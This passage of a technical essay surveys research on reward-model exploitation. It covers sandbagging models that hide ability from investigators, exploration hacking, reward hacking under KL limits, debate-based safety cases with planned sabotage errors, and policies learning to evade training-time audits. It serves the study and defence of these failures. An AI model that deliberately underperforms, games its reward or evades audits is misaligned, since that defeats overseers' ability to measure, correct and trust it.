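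Demonstrations are the most reliable remedy in the experiments. Jang and colleagues restored the performance of their most resistant coding model in about 100 steps, using good answers from a smaller model. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) trained models to hide their ability from a second team of researchers. One correct demonstration of the task restored full performance in every model.

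For a reward model, the demonstrations would have to be exploits, perhaps ones that people or earlier attacks had found. Training on them guarantees only that the copy gets as good as the examples, as far as it can imitate them. It may get better than that if the examples also weaken its general tendency to hold back. Greenblatt and colleagues found that demonstrations from one locked subject often unlocked others, even when each subject had its own password. But neither they nor Taylor and colleagues had much success with demonstrations from tasks on which the model wasn't holding back. Known exploits are therefore most useful if they include some that the copy would have avoided.

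Redwood Research's *Notes on countermeasures for exploration hacking (aka sandbagging)* proposes training several different models together and teaching all of them the best answers that any one finds. A model could then conceal an exploit only if every other model avoided it too. Each failure to conceal one might also make the models less likely to hold back elsewhere, leading to more failures. The evidence for this is weak so far. In the password experiments, a few demonstrations of middling quality had at most a small and inconsistent effect of this kind.

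Developers might prefer to detect a copy that holds back, but the results on detection conflict. An LLM monitor could reliably distinguish Jang and colleagues' models from models that were simply less able. In Taylor and colleagues' game, investigators had to say which of five models were hiding an ability. They classified only one correctly, and two after they were allowed to train the models. The results probably differ because Taylor and colleagues' models were harder to catch. Jang and colleagues' models openly reasoned about underperforming, whereas Taylor and colleagues' had learned to copy a weaker model's answers, and the team that built them had given the innocent models odd habits as decoys.

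Detection was also less reliable because demonstrations sometimes improved the innocent models. This isn't a problem for a red team, which wants the strongest attack it can get. It can give every copy the demonstrations without deciding whether any of them had underperformed on purpose.

All these experiments used models that researchers had made to underperform, and Taylor and colleagues warn that such models may be easier to restore than ones that underperform for reasons of their own. The plain rehearsals offer some protection, because a model that behaves well in a test and badly in the real run has to tell the two apart, and an exact rehearsal contains no differences for it to detect.

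### Stand-ins that miss the real failure

When developers can't measure the failure they are worried about, they have to train copies towards a stand-in, such as putting the wrong year in a summary. The stand-in works if a policy could get away with it in exactly the cases where it could get away with the real failure. Shlegeris and Greenblatt advise choosing a stand-in that includes most of the difficulty of the real failure and has a visible result.

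In the CodeNames experiment, a red team that used negligence as its stand-in would have approved a protocol that failed under bias. In this protocol, a second model points out bad words that the guesser might choose, and the overseer only has to judge these criticisms. This makes up for a negligent overseer, who would otherwise ignore some bad words, but not for a biased one, who looks at them and misjudges them. The incentive lowered the true score from 2.95 to 2.87 with the negligent overseer, and from 2.60 to 2.40 with the biased one. The biased overseer's verdicts were right in only 65% of games, compared with 91% for the negligent overseer.

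Shlegeris and Greenblatt reply that developers can use several stand-ins. They also think imagining a deception is much easier than carrying one out, so people should be able to list the strategies of models somewhat smarter than themselves. They expect this to stop working eventually.

They are more confident about detecting outrageous actions than about detecting answers that are merely less helpful than they could be, and many reward model exploits produce the latter. OpenAI's goblins are an extreme case because there was no single bad answer to mark down. The incentive would therefore have had no effect, though a plain rehearsal of the training run might still have produced the goblin habit before the real run did.

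## Limiting and watching the policy

A stronger red team is less likely to miss exploits that the training run would find. Developers can also limit how far the policy optimises the score, or monitor the run and correct problems during training. Both of these approaches accept that the reward model has exploits. Each therefore replaces the claim that the run will reach no exploit with a different claim, which needs its own evidence.

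| Approach | Replacement claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the optimisation | The policy will stop before its true reward falls much | True quality of policies from similar runs, measured at several distances from the start |
| Retrain the reward model during the run | The scores stay accurate for the answers the policy currently writes | Frequent new comparisons from people whom the policy can't fool |
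| Train by debate, where two AI systems argue before a judge, and continue during deployment | The system errs in at most a small share of cases, and the setting tolerates that many errors | Proofs about the debate, signs that training has converged, and a limit on the harm from each error |
| Audit the policy's answers | Someone will notice an exploit before it does lasting damage | Measured detection rates and delays, and the power to stop the run |

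### How far a policy can safely move

Gao and colleagues used their "gold" reward model to measure how the true reward changes as a policy moves away from its starting point. They expressed the distance as $d$, the square root of the KL divergence. They compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling, where the reward model picks the highest-scoring of $n$ answers. The average gain in true reward followed a different curve for each:

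$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ sets how quickly the reward model's errors reduce that gain. Their values differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model's size and training data.

The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. With invented values of 1 for $\alpha$ and 0.2 for $\beta$, the peak is at a distance of 2.5, or a divergence of 6.25, and the gain there is 1.25. The divergence of best-of-n depends only on $n$:

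$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

A divergence of 6.25 therefore corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. Picking from more would lower the true reward.

The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. If $\alpha$ is 0.6 and $\beta$ is 0.2, the peak is at a distance of 7.4, or a divergence of about 55, with a gain of 1.48. Stopping at half that divergence still gives 95% of the peak gain, but by a divergence of about 400 the gain has fallen to zero. A developer who knows roughly where the peak is can therefore stop well short of it and lose little of the gain.

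The curves predicted new results well. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it held for up to 60,000. They also found that policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence. This is encouraging, because a limit that doesn't depend on the policy's ability avoids the hardest part of the conservative-adversary standard. But they compared only two sizes, and neither policy was capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately. Gao and colleagues warn that their laws may not hold for policies that can.

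A divergence limit also applies only to the method it came from. Reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so a limit that is cautious for one method can be too loose for the other.

Developers usually use a KL penalty to limit how far the policy moves. When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty's strength, the true reward depended only on how far the policy had moved. A stronger penalty made the policy stop moving earlier, much as ending the run early would have. At a given divergence, the penalty raised the reward model's score without measurably improving the true reward. They caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings, but it gives no reason to think the penalty offers any protection beyond limiting how far the policy moves.

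To set the limit, developers need to know when the true reward will start to fall. Bukharin and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the only known reliable way to measure a reward model's robustness was to see how long a policy took to hack it in training. Developers therefore get the evidence for a limit from rehearsals or similar earlier runs, where they check the true reward as training proceeds.

Developers can't avoid the problem by dropping the reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested DPO and two related methods on summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge. Quality again rose and then fell as the divergence grew, and the curve that Gao and colleagues used for reinforcement learning fitted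 the results well. Policies with looser limits often peaked after only a quarter of the training data. The largest model showed little or no decline under one of the methods, though.

### What more comparisons buy

A reward model trained on more comparisons should tolerate more optimisation. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, give a formula for how much more. For $M$ comparisons and a limit of $K$ on the divergence, they prove that the average gain in true reward is at most

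$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of true rewards among possible answers and $p$ is the share of those answers that suit a given prompt. Roughly, the gain scales with the square root of whichever is smaller, $\ln M$ or $K$.

Suppose $p$ is 0.01, an invented figure, and there are 300,000 comparisons. The logarithm is then 8.7, so allowing a divergence above 8.7 can't raise the maximum gain and may lead to exploits. Doubling the number of comparisons raises that threshold by only 0.7 and the maximum gain by 4%. Developers can't expect to make much longer training safe just by collecting a few times as much data of the same kind.

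Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. In the main test, the square root of the logarithm explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain and the plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the exact form is uncertain. The experiments reweighted or selected answers that a fixed model had written, with no policy training or human preferences. Because reinforcement learning needs more divergence for the same gain, a limit taken directly from this formula could also stop a real training run too early.

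### Errors that a small divergence can hide

These curves describe average quality, which can be high even when a small share of answers is very bad. Suppose the starting policy writes an exploit once in a million answers. Raising that rate to one in a hundred adds only about 0.08 to the divergence. A divergence limit of 1 would let the policy write the exploit in about 9.5% of answers.

Whether the policy gains by doing this depends on how extreme the reward model's errors can be. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the errors make the starting policy's scores heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high average score and almost no divergence from the starting policy. Their true reward may be no higher than the starting policy's.

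To see why, compare two invented reward models. The starting policy's answers score above $t$ with probability $1/t^2$ under the first, which is heavy-tailed, and $e^{-t}$ under the second, which is light-tailed. The table shows the divergence from the starting policy needed for a fraction $1/t$ of answers to score above $t$. In each row, this raises the average score by about one point or more.

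| Threshold $t$ | Share of answers above it | Divergence, heavy tail | Divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.14 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.036 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.006 | 0.99 |

When the tail is heavy, the policy can get the same gain with less and less divergence by writing rarer and more extreme answers, so no divergence limit above zero rules this out. When the tail is light, extreme answers are so improbable at the start that making them more common takes too much divergence.

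The theorem shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the score and the divergence would both keep growing. They also tested two open reward models and found scores consistent with light tails. A gradient-guided search on one of them found a string that scored 2.2, while ordinary answers averaged 0.3. Writing that string 1% of the time would have added 13 to the divergence and only about 0.02 to the average score, so a KL limit would have worked well against that exploit.

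Light tails guarantee a good outcome only if the errors are also independent of true quality, and Kwa and colleagues say this condition seems to fail in practice. Length is a likely example, since longer answers can be better and can also get inflated scores. Capping the scores removes the incentive for ever more extreme answers, but ordinary exploits can still work under a cap. Tiwari and colleagues' policy, for example, reached the maximum score with a single sentence.

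### Keeping the reward model up to date

Shlegeris and Greenblatt, who proposed testing oversight with models trained to fool it, accept that reward models are hard to make robust. They argue that this matters little if developers keep training the reward model alongside the policy. People judge the policy's latest answers and developers train the reward model on those judgements, so the policy can't exploit any one flaw for long. The reward model then needs to be accurate only for what the current policy writes. If they are right, a fragile reward model mainly means that developers need more labelled answers.

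Gao and colleagues' curve gives some support to this argument. If developers divide a run into $k$ rounds of equal distance and retrain the reward model before each, the predicted gain becomes

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d + \beta \ln k)$$

With the earlier values for reinforcement learning, four rounds raise the gain at a distance of 7.4 from 1.48 to about 3.5. The formula assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round and that the rounds' distances add up to the total distance. Gao and colleagues expect it to fail when the rounds become very short. Each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount, so going from 32 rounds to 64 adds only as much as going from one to two.

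*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, a 2023 essay by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, is less optimistic, and Shlegeris and Greenblatt say they disagree with it. The essay argues that the policy might exploit the reward model faster than people can correct it, or might learn to fool the people too. It points out that reward models still gave high scores to gibberish after several rounds of feedback. FAR.AI's researchers had also trained an attacker that beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program, in 97% of games, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. They estimate a 20% chance that anyone will solve this kind of vulnerability before AI transforms society.

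The two sides agree that reward models will remain exploitable. FAR.AI recommends work on "fault-tolerant" methods, which still function when a helper model has flaws. Shlegeris and Greenblatt in effect hold that regular retraining already provides much of this tolerance. The two sides therefore disagree about speed and about how much a reward model learns from each correction.

In an earlier example, an exploit's odds grew by a factor of $e^{0.1}$ per update, and the exploit took about a hundred updates to go from one answer in 25,000 to half of all answers. Suppose developers retrain the reward model every 50 updates on 1,000 new comparisons, which contain 2,000 answers. When the exploit makes up one answer in 25,000, the sample has an 8% chance of containing it. Fifty updates later, the exploit makes up 0.6% of answers, and the sample will contain about a dozen copies. If a dozen labelled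 examples are enough to correct the reward model, the exploit never becomes common. Otherwise, it will make up nearly half of all answers by the next retraining.

Correcting a reward model for known exploits may also fail to prevent new ones. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to reply as a counsellor, using a reward model based on clinical psychologists' preferences. They identified the habits that the reward model overrated, then retrained it on the original 30,000 pairs plus about 15,000 that targeted those habits. A policy trained against the new version also exploited it, mostly in new ways. The two versions were almost equally accurate on test comparisons (78.5% and 78.6%), so an ordinary benchmark would not have shown which exploits remained.

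This result supports FAR.AI's view that repairs don't make a reward model robust. It is weaker evidence against Shlegeris and Greenblatt, because Baldo and colleagues repaired the reward model only once. Continued retraining would also have covered the new exploits. A fair test would retrain the reward model throughout a long run and measure how common each exploit became before a correction took effect.

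Retraining can't correct an error that the people giving feedback share. If they prefer a persuasive wrong answer, each new round of comparisons trains the reward model to score it higher. Shlegeris and Greenblatt agree that the whole oversight process, including the people, has to be robust to the policy. Under their argument, developers don't have to show that the reward model is robust, but they still have to show that the process used to correct it is robust.

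### A safety case built on a low error rate

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau et al., 2025) describes the safety argument a developer could make when people can no longer judge a system's answers unaided. In debate training, two AI systems argue about an answer, a judge decides who is right, and the systems receive rewards accordingly. The hope is that honesty becomes the winning strategy because each side has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

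The example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. It works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and returns something like a research paper. The developer then resets the data centre. To show that the agent won't sabotage the research, the developer defends four claims:

1. Training has reached a state close to the debate's equilibrium, where neither side could do much better with a different strategy.
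2. In any such state, the system makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases, $\varepsilon'$.
3. Continued training during deployment keeps the error rate below a slightly higher limit, $\varepsilon$.
4. The system can't cause an unacceptable outcome at that error rate.

None of the four claims depends on a red team finding nothing. Buhl and colleagues use red-teaming only to support a side claim, that they have not overlooked another way the judging process could go wrong. The fourth claim assumes that every remaining error is as harmful as possible.

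Suppose an agent takes 200 actions per session with an error rate of 1%, and sabotage requires at least ten bad actions. If errors are independent, the chance of ten or more errors in one session is about one in 25,000. But an agent that planned its errors could make ten in one session and none in the next four, and still average 1%. Buhl and colleagues reset the data centre to make coordination harder, though they acknowledge that copies of the same system might coordinate without communicating.

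The first claim has the largest gap, because the system might hold back during training, as a red team's copy of the policy might. Buhl and colleagues therefore require "exploration guarantees", evidence that the system isn't passing up large rewards, and say that nobody yet knows how to get them. They suggest, for example, training one debater further while the other stays fixed, to see whether the fixed one had missed a strong counterargument. But more exploration helps only if the reward is trustworthy, because with a flawed reward model it would find more exploits.

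The debate still needs an accurate judge, and in this proposal a model that simulates human judgement acts as the judge during training. Its random errors should average out, but debaters could learn to exploit systematic errors, much as a policy exploits a reward model. Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be among the hardest requirements to meet. They conclude that the argument "is not strong with current techniques".

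### Auditing during training

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises work on alignment safety cases for focusing on whether a finished system is safe to deploy. It argues that developers should use a safety case throughout a system's life to manage possible harms. For a reward model, that life includes the training run, when exploits start to spread.

Xiaomi and General Reasoning audited their coding agents during training, as described earlier. Baldo and colleagues did something similar for learned reward models and compared the results with unaudited runs. Every five updates, a large language model read 32 of the policy's recent answers and their scores. It looked for undesirable habits that the reward model seemed to favour and could add one at a time to a list of penalties. A smaller model then checked every answer against the list, and the reward became

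$$r_{\text{new}} = r - 0.5 \times (\text{number of penalties that apply})$$

In counselling, the share of replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60% without auditing. With auditing, it rose similarly at first, then fell once the list covered that opening. By the end, nearly every creative-writing story from the unaudited policy contained the word "galactic".

The table shows scores on separate benchmarks that played no part in training.

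| Task and training | Best score | Score after 200 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling, with auditing | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Creative writing, reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Creative writing, with auditing | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Auditing reduced the decline by more than half but didn't eliminate it. The language model that wrote the penalties also graded the counselling benchmark, which could have favoured the audited policy. When Baldo and colleagues used a different grader, Kimi K3, the final gap was slightly larger, at 4.06 versus 3.54.

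The method is better at finding common habits than rare failures. In each audit, the auditor reads two answers from each of 16 groups, and a penalty requires examples from at least two groups. Even if the auditor recognises every example, and examples occur independently, a single audit has an 84% chance of catching a habit that appears in 10% of answers, a 47% chance at 5%, and only a 4% chance at 1%. Frequent audits partly compensate, but an exploit that appears once in 10,000 answers would probably go unnoticed throughout a run. That may be acceptable for an exploit like "Okay", but not for advice that could kill a patient.

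Baldo and colleagues acknowledge that their method can act on an exploit only after it appears in the policy's answers. Developers can estimate how quickly it acts by planting exploits of different kinds and frequencies and recording when the auditor reports each one. Without such a test, developers can't tell whether an audit that reports nothing has missed an exploit, and a failed search has the same weakness.

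The policy can also learn to pass the audit. Once a penalty affects the reward, training favours answers that escape the penalty, including ones that keep the fault in a form the judge doesn't recognise. FAR.AI notes in an essay that if developers use a check outside the reward to decide when to stop or change a run, this also selects to some extent for policies that pass the check. Developers should therefore keep at least one check that they use rarely and never train on.

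### Harm before a correction

How much harm can occur before a correction depends on how bad each decision can be and how many decisions the system makes in the meantime. Buhl and colleagues write these as $\rho$, the most that a single decision can cost, and $k$, the delay before retraining. They call a setting low-stakes if $\rho k$ is small compared with everything at stake. Over $T$ decisions, the total loss compared with an aligned system grows in proportion to at most

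$$\rho k\sqrt{T} + \rho\varepsilon' T$$

The first term comes from delay and the second from errors that training never removes. If $\rho$ is 1, $k$ is 10 and $\varepsilon'$ is 1%, the terms are 1,000 and 100 after 10,000 decisions, and both are 10,000 after a million. From then on, the errors contribute more than the delay, so faster retraining alone would do little to reduce the loss.

In an ordinary preference-training run, the policy's answers go only to a grader, so a mistake does little harm beyond using extra computing power to repeat part of the run. Limits, retraining and audits can all work well, provided developers restore an earlier version of the policy when they find an exploit. If they only repair the reward model and continue, the policy may keep some of the behavior it learned from the exploit. If an agent can reach the internet during training, however, a single action might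 do damage that restoring an earlier version would not undo.

After release, a policy can make a very large number of decisions before a fault is corrected. Suppose it answers a million questions a day and an exploit affects 0.1% of the answers. If developers take three days to withdraw the policy, as OpenAI did with its flattering GPT-4o update, users will receive 3,000 bad answers. A limit on optimisation does not correct faults at this stage. Retraining and audits do, but only if people or auditors recognise the faults. A fault that they all accept could remain indefinitely.

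Buhl and colleagues say that the third and fourth claims of their safety case fail where a few errors could be catastrophic, because continued training comes too late. One idea they offer is to check candidate actions before the system carries any out. This would prevent some harm, but the check would have to catch a dangerous action the first time the system proposed it.
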